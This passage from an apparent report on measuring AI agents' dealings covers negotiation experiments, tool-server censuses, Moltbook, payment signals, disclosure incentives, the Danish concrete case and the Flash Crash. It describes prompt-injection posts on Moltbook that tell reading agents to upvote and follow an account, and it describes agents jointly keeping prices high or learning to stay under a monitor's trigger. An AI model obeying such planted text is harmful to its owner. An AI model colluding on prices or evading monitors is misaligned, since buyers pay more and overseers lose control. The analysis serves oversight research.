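People who choose a strong agent might be richer than people who choose a weak one, or buy different things, so comparing the prices the two groups pay would not show which agent gets better prices. Assigning the agents at random tends to average out such differences. The remaining gap in prices then estimates the average loss from using the weaker agent, but not how much any one person lost.

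The comparison takes many deals. Suppose a stronger agent saves $2.50 per purchase on average, while prices vary with a standard deviation of $15 for other reasons. For an 80% chance of detecting the saving at the usual 5% threshold, the number of purchases needed with each agent is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (15 / 2.5)² ≈ 565

A household that bought one item a week would need almost 22 years to make 1,130 purchases, while a large marketplace might handle that many in an hour. Anthropic needed fewer purchases because it compared sales of the same item, which removed much of the other variation.

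In a real market, an agent's vendor is best placed to run the test, since it can assign customers to different models the way software companies already test new features. But it has little reason to publish the result if customers on its cheaper plan are overpaying. It would also have to decide whether it is fair to do as Anthropic did and give people a worse agent without telling them.

A retailer with thousands of supplier contracts would want to know which of two vendors' agents gets better deals, and could find out by dividing the contracts between them at random. A marketplace usually cannot choose its users' agents, but it could shuffle the order in which offers reach them to measure the advantage of replying first. A consumer group could send two agents to the same shops with identical instructions. It could also use the method in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, which expresses a marketing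 cue's influence as the price premium it can offset. If a "bestseller" badge makes an agent as likely to choose a $105 kettle as an identical one at $100, the badge is worth $5.

These tests estimate how much a better agent would help one person if everyone else kept theirs. If every buyer upgraded, sellers would be dealing with better agents, and prices might change. The tests also would not reveal whether sellers' agents were jointly keeping prices high, because buyers would pay the inflated price with either agent.

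### The comparison with human negotiators

People have never known what a better human negotiator would have got for them, so this problem is not unique to AI agents. A homeowner who sells through an estate agent doesn't learn what another estate agent would have got for the house. For many people, the alternative to using an AI agent is paying the list price. *PieArena* (2026) compared leading models with 167 human sessions from an elite business school and found that the models negotiate at the level of MBA students. An agent that loses to a stronger one may still get a better deal than its owner would have.

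The homeowner can, however, rely on professional duties and ask her neighbours what deals they got. The duties of AI negotiators are still unsettled. In *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, Loupia (2026) reports that Anthropic is consulting law firms about how they defend a client without crushing the other side.

Comparing deals with neighbours is also less useful if everyone uses the same model, because a shared mistake makes every deal look normal. Human agents make different mistakes, so a bad deal may stand out. Switching models may not help, since *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that most models used the same tactics and ignored how strong their bargaining position was. Results still vary with the owner. *Agentic Interactions* (Imas, Lee and Misra, 2025) found that results varied at least as much between agents with human-written instructions as between people bargaining for themselves.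 In Project Deal, however, telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to prices, so a disappointed owner may not know whether to change the instructions or the model.

A model's bad habit can also affect more people than an estate agent's, because it can reach everyone who uses the model rather than one agent's clients. A loss of $2.45 on each of ten million purchases comes to $24.5 million, yet no single buyer has lost enough to complain. Buyers may also look around less. *The Evolution of Digital Search* (2026) warns that recommendations that seem good can make people less interested in exploring other options.

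Agents offer a new way to find out what deal someone might have got instead, because software can repeat a negotiation without remembering the first attempt. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices sent agents to trade books. The company then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the model affected the negotiating results more than the instructions did.

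The server buyer could not do this alone. Once its new agent made a different offer, the old log would contain no reply to it, and the buyer cannot run supplier B's agent to get one. Anthropic could repeat the trades because it ran the agents on both sides, and a marketplace that hosted both could do the same. But B would have good reason to refuse, since a buyer who saw enough repeats could work out B's price floor.

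A replay also cannot supply information the agent never had about its owner. After a five-minute chat in Project Swap, the agents' rankings of books matched their owners' on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic attributed most of the market's shortfall to this missing information, not to poor trading. In Project Deal, one employee found when he collected his purchases that his agent had bought him the exact snowboard he already owned. A stronger model might have paid less, but without knowing what he owned, it could still have bought the snowboard.

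## What outsiders can measure from public traces

Researchers who cannot run the agents on either side of a deal have to rely on public sources, such as tool directories, forums where agents post, and figures that companies choose to release. From these, they can learn a lot about what agents can do, but much less about what different companies' agents do together.

### Directories of tools

Agents act through tools, so the tools that developers publish give some idea of what agents are for. Many of these tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024 as an open standard for connecting agents to other software. A small program called an MCP server offers one or more tools, such as a database search or a transfer from a digital wallet. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) reports a census of these servers taken for the UK's AI Security Institute.

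Stein searched GitHub, where programmers publish code, and Smithery, a directory of MCP servers, and found 73,338 candidate servers. After removing duplicates, entries that no user had "starred" and pages that were not tool servers, Stein had 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools. An AI model then sorted the tools into those that read information, those that reason about it and those that change something outside the agent. People with postgraduate degrees in machine learning labelled samples without seeing the model's answers, and agreed with it 81% of the time.

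Tools that take actions, such as editing a file or sending money, rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. They made up only 36% of the tools that developers had published, so the 65% reflects what people chose to install. Much of the growth came from general tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer.

This census also produced the figures given earlier for AI-written tool servers, which rose from 6% of new servers in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Stein looked for signs of AI authorship in each server's first month, such as a coding agent's name in the history of changes. Both figures are probably too low, since code copied from a chatbot leaves no such sign. In a check on 197 servers, a commercial detector judged 85 of the descriptions to be AI-written, and Stein's method had flagged only 24 of those 85 servers. Some of the rise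 may come from programmers switching from chatbots to coding agents, which often add their names automatically.

The census can give regulators early warning. An unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared on GitHub in December 2024, months before Anthropic and OpenAI built one into their own products. In a trial with the UK's financial authorities, Stein found that the number of servers that could carry out payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The count covers published servers, some of which may never have handled a payment.

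Download figures exist for only 3,854 of the servers. The figures leave out tools that companies build for themselves and most tools that run on a provider's machines. Stein cautions that the figures may mostly show what developers are trying out. Browser tools are especially uninformative, because an agent with a browser might be reading the news or ordering $18,000 of servers. The method would stop working if agents wrote their own tools as they needed them.

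Some directories list agents instead of tools. Agentverse's public registry has more than 36,000 agents, according to *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web*, but its search service returns at most 10,000 results, so a researcher who relied on it would miss most of the agents. The registry gives an agent's address and the message formats it supports, but not whether the agent has ever done business with anyone.

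### What a million downloads could mean

Suppose a purchasing tool has a million downloads in a month, and an outsider wants to know how many exchanges between firms it handled. The number is

E = D × a × c × f + X

where

- D is the number of downloads.
- a is the share of downloads that become working installations.
- c is the average number of times each installation uses the tool that month.
- f is the share of those uses that involve another firm's agent.
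- X is the number of exchanges through copies that the download count missed.

The outsider knows only D. The table sets X to zero and shows three situations that would all produce a million downloads.

| Situation | a | c | f | Exchanges | Average value | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test machines reinstall the tool before every test | 0% | – | – | 0 | – | $0 |
| A few small firms try it out | 10% | 100 | 1% | 100,000 | $20 | $2 million |
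| Large firms use it for routine orders | 50% | 1,000 | 2% | 10 million | $500 | $5 billion |

Even the last row is not an upper limit, because a company can download the tool once, keep a copy on its own server and install it on thousands of machines. That adds one to D and perhaps millions to X. Inspecting the machines would not be enough either. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which covers finding unapproved agents on company computers, points out that configuration files show an agent is installed even when it is not running.

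Growth in downloads is only slightly more informative. If downloads double, exchanges double only if the other quantities keep pace. If people began reinstalling tools before each test, downloads would rise without any increase in exchanges. A provider that runs the tool on its own machines could narrow the range considerably by publishing how many calls it receives. To count only the exchanges between firms, it would also need to know who was on the other side of each call.

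### Moltbook

The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, on 28 January 2026. People may read it, but only agents are supposed to post. It gave researchers a rare chance to study a large body of messages between different people's agents.

*Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (Riegler and Gautam, 2026) covers 19,802 posts collected over 72 hours in the platform's first days. It counted 506 posts, or 2.6%, that contained prompt injections, meaning text written to make an AI system that reads it follow the writer's instructions. One account posted 60 of these, nearly all identical, telling any agent that read them to upvote the post and follow another account.

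The 506 posts are attempts, and Riegler and Gautam did not measure how many agents obeyed them, though they call the techniques effective. They also report that one account made 61% of "API injection attempts", meaning 17 of 28 comments that contained ready-made commands for agents to run. They counted these comments separately from the 506 posts.

Riegler and Gautam's sample covered about 45% of the platform's posts but only 1% of its comments, and fewer than 1% of the 1.5 million registered accounts had posted. They suggested that the silent accounts could be a "dormant botnet" waiting for instructions. A simpler explanation is that most of them were empty. The security firm Wiz, which found the platform's database exposed, reported that the 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 people.

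Other researchers' counts of attacks differ because their definitions do. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) studied nine days of posts and classed 3.7% of attacks as prompt injection and 31.9% as social engineering, which works by persuasion. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a study by Manik that found "action-inducing language" in 18.4% of posts. That category could include both attacks and harmless suggestions to try a new tool.

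Activity statistics alone can also make agents seem to have interacted more than they did. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) found many of the patterns seen in human forums, such as a few posts attracting most of the attention. But *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) analysed what agents wrote in 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments, and found that 64.6% of the links between a comment and its post involved no argument for or against the post. Zhang and colleagues found that only 4.1% of interaction was reciprocal.

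Outsiders also cannot be certain who wrote the posts. At first the platform did not check that a poster was an agent, and a journalist from *Wired* posted there himself. In February the platform introduced a puzzle that software can solve faster than people, but a person can get past it by giving it to an AI model. Some real agents were also following instructions. In Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, Riegler says that the most prolific manipulators "were instructed to have this behaviour".

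Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026. A Meta executive said the platform's team had created a registry of verified agents "tethered to human owners", according to The Decoder's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the Reddit-style platform built for AI agents*. By June the site listed 2.9 million registered agents, but only 206,839 (7%) had a verified human owner. Researchers could apparently still collect posts after the sale, since the October version of De Marzo, Marin and Garcia's paper covers more than 4 million.

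Meta's larger plans involve its own agent, Muse. According to *Zuckerberg Wants To Build A Giant Online Network Of AI Agents* (Yildirim, 2026), Mark Zuckerberg said in October that he wanted "billions of Muses" working together for people and businesses. How they would do so is unclear. Meta could run such a network without letting outsiders read any of the messages.

### How far Moltbook resembles commerce

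Agents post on Moltbook alongside their main jobs. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) compares them to programmers who answer questions on a public forum in their spare time. An agent that rambles there may be precise when it negotiates a contract, because it then has a budget, a counterparty and a task to finish. The lack of real conversation on Moltbook is therefore weak evidence about how purchasing agents behave.

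The platform's instructions also shaped what researchers saw. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that agents ignored advice such as "stay on topic" until it became an explicit step in the checklist they followed. A firm that gave its agent different steps would probably get different behaviour.

The attacks are more relevant because they exploit a weakness that commercial agents share. An agent reads a supplier's catalogue much as it reads a forum post, and either can contain planted instructions. Moltbook shows that when anyone can put text in front of other people's agents, some people will try to manipulate those agents within days. But the 2.6% rate is not a reliable estimate for a marketplace, where identity checks might discourage attackers or the chance to steal money might make them try harder.

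Even on Moltbook, outsiders could not see everything. The database Wiz found included private messages between agents. If agents made deals on the platform, they could have made them in those messages, which no study of public posts would include.

### Agents in web traffic

A website can count the visiting agents that it can recognise. A visiting program normally sends a user-agent string, a short label that names the software. The site can check whether the request comes from an internet address that the agent's developer has published, or ask for a cryptographic signature, as with the agent identifiers described earlier. It can also look for behaviour that is unusual in people, such as filling in a long form in under a second.

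These checks work best on agents that cooperate. Any program can identify itself as an ordinary browser, and an agent running on someone's home computer has the same internet address as its owner. A site that tries to detect agents by their behaviour will miss those that act slowly and may flag people who use accessibility software.

Retailers' policies affect whether agents identify themselves. In September 2026, Amazon blocked Meta's Muse from shopping on its site, citing security, privacy and transparency (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

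A US appeals court lifted an order that had stopped the AI company Perplexity's agent from buying things on Amazon for its users. The judges held that the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). In September the court left that ruling in place (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). Retailers may therefore have to depend on technical blocks, which give developers a reason to make their agents harder to recognise.

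If agents identify themselves less often, a count that relies on them doing so could fall even as their visits rise. Suppose agents visit a shop 10,000 times in January and identify themselves on 80% of visits, so the shop counts 8,000. In June they visit 20,000 times, but identify themselves on only 35% of visits after several retailers start blocking agents. The shop now counts 7,000, an eighth fewer than in January, although the true number of visits has doubled.

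The shop could not fix this by multiplying its count by a constant, even if it knew how many agents were hiding, because agents that hide are likely to differ from those that don't. They may be comparing prices for a competitor, for example, or buying up scarce tickets, and a regulator might most want to know about these uses.

Most data on website visits is private. A website's owner holds its visitor logs, and outsiders see only the totals that the owner, or a company that handles traffic for many sites, decides to publish. A visit is also weak evidence of dealings between firms, since a shopping agent may be reading a page written for people, with no other agent involved.

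### Payments that identify an agent

Agent-payment schemes give a better count of completed purchases, because Mastercard's Agent Pay and AP2 signal that an agent is paying. A card issuer could use AP2's record of whether a person was present to track how often agents spend money unattended. But as in the server purchase, neither the merchant nor the issuer sees the losing offers.

A payment carries the signal only when the agent uses the scheme. If an agent types its owner's card number into an ordinary checkout page, the merchant and the bank see what looks like a purchase by the cardholder. The number of payments that carry the signal is therefore a minimum for the number agents make, and a rise could mean that agents are buying more or that more of them are using the scheme.

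Large purchases between businesses may not involve a card. If the server buyer paid supplier B's invoice by bank transfer, the banks would see the two companies and the $18,000, but not that agents had agreed on the price. The 0.4% share of online transactions that Mastercard cited covers e-commerce, so it does not measure how much of the trade between businesses agents handle.

Agentverse's payment system accepts ordinary money through the payment company Stripe and also accepts digital currencies, which leave a more public trail. Anyone can look up the time and amount of a transfer on a public blockchain, but they cannot tell from the wallet addresses who owns the wallets, what the payment was for, or whether a person or an agent sent it.

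Stein proposes that financial authorities track agents' share of all transactions, how much agents' transactions cluster in certain markets or at certain times, and how closely agents' actions are correlated. Such data would show if many agents suddenly moved deposits out of one bank. Authorities would need the payment companies' records, because the published totals are far too coarse.

### What developers say about their agents

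Researchers can also study what developers publish about their products, as the AI Agent Index does systematically. Its first edition covered 67 systems, and Stein cites its finding that about three-quarters specialised in software engineering or operating a computer. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 leading agents in more detail, using public documents and correspondence with developers. It found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 agents, and none from outside testers for 23.

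Those numbers measure only what developers disclose. A developer may test its agent thoroughly and publish nothing, or publish a long safety document that leaves out the tests that went badly. Documents written at release also can't show which other companies' agents a product will later interact with.

Developers know more about actual use, and some publish summaries of it. Stein compares several of these summaries with the public tool downloads. The table shows the share of each that concerned work in computing and mathematics.

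| Source | Period | What it counts | Share in computing and mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Bing Copilot | January–September 2024 | Conversations | 6.5% |
| Anthropic's Claude.ai | November 2025 | Conversations | 36.0% |
| Perplexity's Comet browser agent | July–October 2025 | Queries | 30.4% |
| OpenRouter, which gives access to many developers' models | May–November 2025 | Tokens (pieces of text) | 58.0% |
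| Public MCP servers | November 2024–February 2026 | Downloads | 92.0% |

The shares differ partly because the sources count different things. A programming task can use thousands of times as many tokens as a question about the weather, so it counts for far more in OpenRouter's token totals than in a count of conversations. Programmers also install tools from public directories more than other people do. Most queries from Comet's users are for things other than writing software, but an outsider who had only the download figures would conclude that agents do almost nothing else.

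None of these figures counts exchanges with another company's agent. Perplexity's data include the sites Comet visits most, such as Google's, but not what the agent was allowed to do there. OpenRouter's data show that requests involving tools had reached about 15% of tokens by late 2025, but they don't distinguish a tool that searches a user's own files from one that sends an offer to a supplier.

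A developer that keeps the text passing through its models could try to produce such a count from it, but may not be able to tell from the messages whether the counterparty was an agent or a person. It would also miss negotiations in which neither side used its models, and two developers whose models were on opposite sides would each count the same deal.

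## Why firms keep records private, and when disclosure does harm

Developers, marketplaces and payment companies could answer many questions about agents' dealings from their own files, but they publish little of that information. Some of their reasons for secrecy are good, and others mainly protect the firm. A good reason to keep a record from a rival may be a poor reason to keep it from a regulator.

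### What firms want to protect

Agents' logs often contain personal data. If a customer asks an insurer's agent about a claim, the log may include her diagnosis, address and bank details. Once the insurer shares the log, it can't control what the recipient does with those details. Reid and colleagues describe a partial remedy, in which the agent works only with placeholders such as "customer ID" and separate software fills in the values that a particular recipient may see. An investigator could then follow the exchange without learning who the customer was. Privacy is therefore a strong reason to hide personal details, but not the rest of the log.

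Contractual confidentiality is a weaker reason to keep records private. A vendor that has promised never to show its clients' logs to anyone must keep that promise, but the firms chose those terms and could add an exception for investigations to their next contract.

Trade secrets deserve more protection. If the server buyer learned that supplier B would accept $16,000, it would have no reason to offer $18,000. B can reasonably withhold its price floor from buyers and rivals, but it has much less reason to withhold it from a regulator that doesn't buy servers.

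A firm's records may also show competitors how far its technology has advanced. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models an AI laboratory that finds evidence of a dangerous capability. A warning would help others defend themselves, but it would also hint at the laboratory's progress, and a rival might respond by investing sooner. In the model, advanced laboratories withhold warnings more often because they have more to lose if a rival tries to catch up. Paying laboratories to report produces more warnings but makes each one more likely to speed up the rival. The result is theoretical and concerns research races, but a firm that discovered a fault in a new bargaining agent could face a similar choice.

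Security can justify keeping some details secret even from the firms taking part. Suppose a marketplace automatically pauses trading when agents draw too heavily on a shared resource. Reid and colleagues advise against telling participants exactly what triggers the pause, because their agents could learn to stay just below the limit. A firm also has good reason to keep a security flaw secret, but only until it is fixed.

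Legal liability gives firms a strong motive for secrecy but little justification for it, since an injured person may need the hidden records. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) cites evidence that insurers have sometimes helped policyholders hide damning information to protect them from lawsuits. There is still a practical case for some legal protection, because employees may stop writing candid notes about faults if they expect every note to end up in court.

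### What monitoring costs

Some of the best public figures on cost come from Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which screen conversations with its Claude models for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimates that the first version added 23.7% to computing costs, based on the length of 1,000 randomly chosen exchanges from Claude.ai.

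Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced the extra computing by checking conversations in two stages. A simple program called a probe reads calculations the model already makes, which takes almost no additional computing. The probe passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a classifier that needs more computing. The new system needs 3.5% of the extra computing that the old one did, or about 0.8% of the computing used to run the model (0.035 × 23.7%). Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a similar figure, roughly 1%, for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0.

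A company that rents its model from a developer usually couldn't copy this method, because it can't read the model's internal calculations. An intermediate version with two stages but no probe needed 27.8% as much extra computing as the original, which would add about 6.6% to the cost of running the model. These classifiers also look for one kind of content within a single conversation, so checking whether an agent has exceeded its authority may cost more. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company now monitors all external use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, "with significant compute cost", but gives no figure.

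Short records can be cheap to store. The tamper-evident log described earlier used 512 bytes per event, so a million events would take about half a gigabyte. Saving people's time is harder. Cunningham and colleagues' system refused 0.05% of ordinary requests without involving a person. If a monitor for purchasing agents instead sent that share of a million daily messages to human reviewers, they would receive 500 cases a day. At ten minutes each, these would take 83 hours, which would fill the working day of more than ten people. Cybersecurity teams already struggle with such queues, and Srikumar and Nguyen cite a burnout rate of 71% among staff in security operations centres.

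Cost is therefore a reasonable argument against having people review every exchange, but a poor one against monitoring large purchases. It is also a poor reason to withhold logs that a firm already keeps, though removing personal details from them takes some work.

### Who gains from finding a problem

A firm is more likely to pay for monitoring if it expects to save money by catching problems. Suppose fraudsters are tricking a supplier's agent into paying $2,000 a week in fake invoices. A monitor that costs $500 a week and catches every fake invoice leaves the supplier $1,500 a week better off. Monitoring also saves money when it catches malfunctions such as an agent ordering twice the stock it needs.

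When agents' joint behaviour raises prices, the supplier has the opposite incentive. In the earlier pricing example, each supplier earned $10,000 a week while both kept their prices high and $6,000 at the competitive price. A supplier that found and ended the pattern would lose $4,000 a week, plus the cost of the monitor. Reid and colleagues argue that because the deployer typically benefits from algorithmic collusion while consumers pay, a marketplace's shared rules must require firms to look for it.

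A large enough fine could change this calculation. An extra $4,000 a week comes to $208,000 a year. If the supplier had a 5% chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed $4.16 million for the expected penalty to be larger than the gain. Tacit collusion is often legal, in which case there would be no fine.

Buyers have a reason to investigate because they pay the higher prices, but the sellers hold the most useful evidence. Each buyer's loss may also be too small to justify the effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as a general problem with AI risks: companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. A marketplace might investigate if high prices were driving buyers away, but it may also profit from those prices if it takes a percentage of each sale.

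Even when every firm would benefit from the information, each may wait for another to provide it. Suppose 20 firms use similar agents, and one discovers an attack that works on all of them. Reporting it would cost that firm $50,000 in legal fees and lost business, and would save each of the other 19 firms $10,000. The group would gain $140,000, but the reporting firm would gain nothing, because it already knew about the attack. If each firm reported one such attack a year, each would spend $50,000 and save $190,000. But any single firm could avoid spending the $50,000 by staying silent, and still save $190,000 by reading the others' reports.

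### Concrete prices in Denmark

Disclosure can harm the firm that discloses or the people named in its records. Publishing firms' prices can also harm their customers, as happened in Denmark in the 1990s.

Danish suppliers of ready-mixed concrete published list prices but gave many customers large, confidential discounts, averaging between 25% and 31% depending on the grade. Denmark's Competition Council believed that more open prices would help builders shop around. In October 1993, it decided to collect invoice prices for two grades of concrete from 18 plants in three regions and publish them roughly every quarter. For each plant, it gave the list price, the average price paid and the average of the five lowest prices. The figures were usually about three months old when they appeared.

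Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, found that average prices rose by 15% to 20% within a year, while inflation was 1% to 2%. The Council released its first figures on 8 April 1994 and its second on 5 July. The change was clearest around Aarhus, where prices at the four competing plants rose by 20% to 25% between the April and July samples. Early on, prices there had varied by up to 30% around the average, but by the end they were within about 2% to 4% of it.

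According to the paper, discounts had been worth giving because they were secret. A plant could offer one builder a low price and win the order without its rivals finding out. Once the Council published each plant's prices, rivals could see who was undercutting them and respond, so a discount was less likely to win extra business for long. The largest discounts disappeared. A trade association probably could not have done the same, because members who gave secret discounts would also have had a reason to lie about them. The Council's figures came from invoices, so firms could trust them.

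Albaek and colleagues also considered more ordinary explanations. Demand was recovering, and concrete production rose by almost 20% in 1994 but remained below its 1991 level. Plants had plenty of spare capacity. Even in 1987, when output was more than 50% higher than in 1994, they had used only about 41% of their capacity. Wages and energy prices barely moved, and cement became cheaper.

Prices rose less in the other two regions, which fits the explanation. The Council sampled only half of Copenhagen's plants, and those it sampled in Northern Jutland were too far apart to compete closely. But the study had no prices from before January 1994 and none from regions where the Council published nothing. The Council held some earlier data but refused to share it. Without a comparison group, the study cannot rule out every other cause, although it cites US research that found a similar rise in railway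 freight rates after Congress required firms to disclose contract terms.

The Council stopped publishing the prices of concrete in December 1996. It acknowledged that the gap between actual and list prices had narrowed only because actual prices had risen.

### Would agents make the effect stronger?

An agent could read the Council's figures in a second, but that speed would make little difference if the figures were already three months old. It would matter more if the Council published prices as firms charged them.

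Suppose a supplier from the pricing example undercuts its rival and earns an extra $6,000 a week. If the rival finds out after three months, the supplier has gained $78,000. Competitive prices would cost the supplier $4,000 a week, so the rival would have to hold prices at that level for almost 20 weeks to cancel the gain. If the rival's agent sees the new price within an hour, the supplier has gained only about $36, and an hour and a half of competitive prices would cancel it. Faster detection would therefore make it much easier for sellers to punish price cuts, and so to deter them.

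Many online sellers already react quickly. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports that by 2018 the average product price on Amazon changed every ten minutes. Seeing rivals' prices may have helped keep prices high in experiments by Bichler and colleagues, although the agents that saw only their own profits also set prices differently.

Customers' agents could instead push prices down. A Danish builder had to read an official newsletter and telephone another plant, but a purchasing agent could check every seller before each order. If enough buyers switched immediately, a seller might gain a lot from a price cut even if its rivals responded within an hour. The benefit would be greatest in markets with many sellers. Danish builders typically had fewer than five plants within reach, and with so few sellers, faster publication would probably raise prices more often than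 it lowered them.

### What competitors may tell one another

Competition law also limits what firms can share. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, exchanging current prices or future pricing plans with competitors can be illegal without proof of its effects. Competitors could also be colluding if they share commercially sensitive data through an intermediary, such as a shared pricing tool. The Commission notes that automated, real-time exchange gives firms the greatest competitive advantage.

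This is a strong reason for suppliers A and B not to send each other their agents' logs. Either can still give its logs to a competition authority, and firms can still share some information with each other. The Commission gives the example of online marketplaces that exchange data about sellers of counterfeit goods. Firms could similarly share a warning about a hidden instruction in a tool server without revealing any prices. Buyers have more freedom. The server buyer may show A's offer to B to get a better price, as long as it isn't helping the suppliers to coordinate.

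### A record of everyone's dealings

Many people would object to a regulator having the records, even if it kept them secret from competitors. A bank statement shows that a woman paid a lawyer, but her agent's log might also show that she asked about divorce, compared the cost of living alone and then decided not to go ahead. If a government collected every agent's exchanges to look for collusion, officials could later search them for other purposes, such as tax or immigration enforcement.

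Such a collection would also attract thieves, and its owner might fail to protect it, as Moltbook failed to protect its agents' private messages.

The surveillance objection is very strong against a central, permanent record of named people's dealings, even though banks and telephone companies already hold sensitive records that authorities can obtain under legal limits. Those records usually contain less about what a person was thinking, and collecting everything in advance is different from asking for one suspect's file. The objection is much weaker against recording the price offers of large companies.

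Investigators often don't need names. To find out whether households' agents all switched energy retailer at once, a regulator needs only the number of switches each hour. Agents can also prove a fact without revealing the details behind it. Reid and colleagues describe an agent that certifies it has sufficient funds without disclosing the account balance.

### Limiting who sees what, and when

These objections apply mainly to full and immediate publication. A disclosure scheme can limit who sees the records, how soon they see them and how much detail they get.

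| Limit | Objections it helps to meet | Problems that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Only a regulator or independent trustee sees the records | Trade secrets; coordination between rivals | Surveillance; theft; legal liability |
| Others see them only after a delay | Coordination between rivals; unrepaired security flaws | Personal data; harms that continue during the delay |
| Others see only totals or averages | Personal data; surveillance; most trade secrets | Small markets; tracing one agent's action |

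Restricting who sees the records deals most directly with the problem in Denmark. The Council could have studied the invoices without publishing them, and it kept collecting prices from the two largest firms after its last publication in April 1996. Without publication, builders would have had no new information to help them find a bargain, but they would probably have kept their discounts. Confidential reporting could also encourage warnings about dangerous capabilities. In Ding's model, adding a narrower confidential channel alongside public warnings can sharply reduce how often a warning leads a rival to speed up.

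The delay needed before disclosure depends on how quickly the information goes out of date. A three-month delay was too short in the Danish concrete market. The RealPage settlement requires private training data to be at least one year old and excludes data from current leases. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), 12 months is the most common lease length and only about 7% of leases are longer. Dixon's *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (2026) reported that a judge approved the settlement in May 2026. Records of what agents do may need longer delays than records of what people do, because a rival could use year-old records to predict the behavior of an agent whose model and instructions have not changed.

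An average hides individual prices only if it covers enough firms. If firm A charges $106 and learns that the average for two sellers is $103, it can work out that firm B charges $100. The RealPage settlement therefore also bars the company from training its existing models to distinguish areas smaller than a state. The European Commission warns that when a few similar firms dominate a stable market, even aggregated data could help them collude.

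Averages can also hide the harm an investigator is looking for, as the three employers' identical rejection rates did. A regulator could instead use pseudonyms to match applicants across the employers, and publish only the number of applicants all three rejected.

A scheme could combine the limits by giving a regulator detailed records immediately and publishing only averages of older data. This would meet most of the objections to disclosure, but it would not give firms a reason to take part. A supplier that earned an extra $4,000 a week from high prices would still lose that money if it reported them, even if only the regulator read the report.

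## Pooling records from many firms

A regulator that received detailed records from every firm would still have to combine them. To count the people whom all three employers rejected, it would need a way to match applicants across the files. The employers would also have to define "rejected" the same way, since one might include people its agent had only ranked low. All three would have to give their files to a body with the right to combine them, and someone there would have to think to ask how many people all three had rejected.

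An investigator can't compare a missing firm with any other firm, so a few missing firms can rule out many comparisons. If seven of a market's ten sellers report their prices, an investigator looking for pairs of sellers whose prices move together can check only 21 of the 45 pairs.

Financial regulators have the most experience combining firms' records. The fullest example is the US stock market, where regulators took almost five months to explain a 2010 crash that lasted about half an hour.

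### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and then largely recovered. The Dow Jones index of 30 large companies fell by nearly 1,000 points, according to the Los Angeles Times' *$4.1-billion trade set off Wall Street ‘flash crash,’ report finds* (2010).

Two agencies had to investigate the crash. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees trading in shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates their preliminary findings to 18 May and their final ones to 30 September, 147 days after the crash.

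The agencies concluded that the trouble began when a fund manager set out to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The manager's software was set to sell 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, whatever the price. Other programs bought contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the software sold faster. Traders who profit from price gaps between markets then spread the fall in futures prices to shares. In *Crash Cart*, his statement as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) wrote that there was "no one culprit" and that disruption had spread widely within minutes.

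The futures all traded on one exchange, whose records showed the account behind each trade. Analysts used these records to sort more than 15,000 accounts by how they traded, and found that 16 high-frequency traders accounted for almost a third of the day's volume.

US shares were traded on many venues, each with its own records, and the SEC had no single record that followed an order from one venue to the next and identified the customer behind it. The most developed audit trail, a time-ordered record of orders and trades, did not cover all listed shares until 2011. Brokers could supply customers' names through a system called "blue sheets", but only when a regulator asked. The SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012) says regulators had to "cobble together disparate data" from incomplete systems.

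Investigators can miss things even in records they have. In April 2015 the US Justice Department brought 22 criminal counts against a trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, according to Encyclopedia.pub. Just before the crash, he had placed thousands of futures orders that he planned to cancel, which could make other traders expect a wave of selling. His orders had gone through the one exchange with good records, but the 2010 report did not mention him. Economists still disagree about how much he contributed to the crash.

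### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The SEC proposed a shared database of orders, the Consolidated Audit Trail, 20 days after the crash. The SEC's *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)* (2017) gives the later dates. The agency adopted the rule in 2012 and approved the exchanges' plan to carry it out in 2016. The exchanges chose a contractor in 2017 and voted to replace it in 2019. They reported that the system was complete in July 2024, more than 14 years after the crash.

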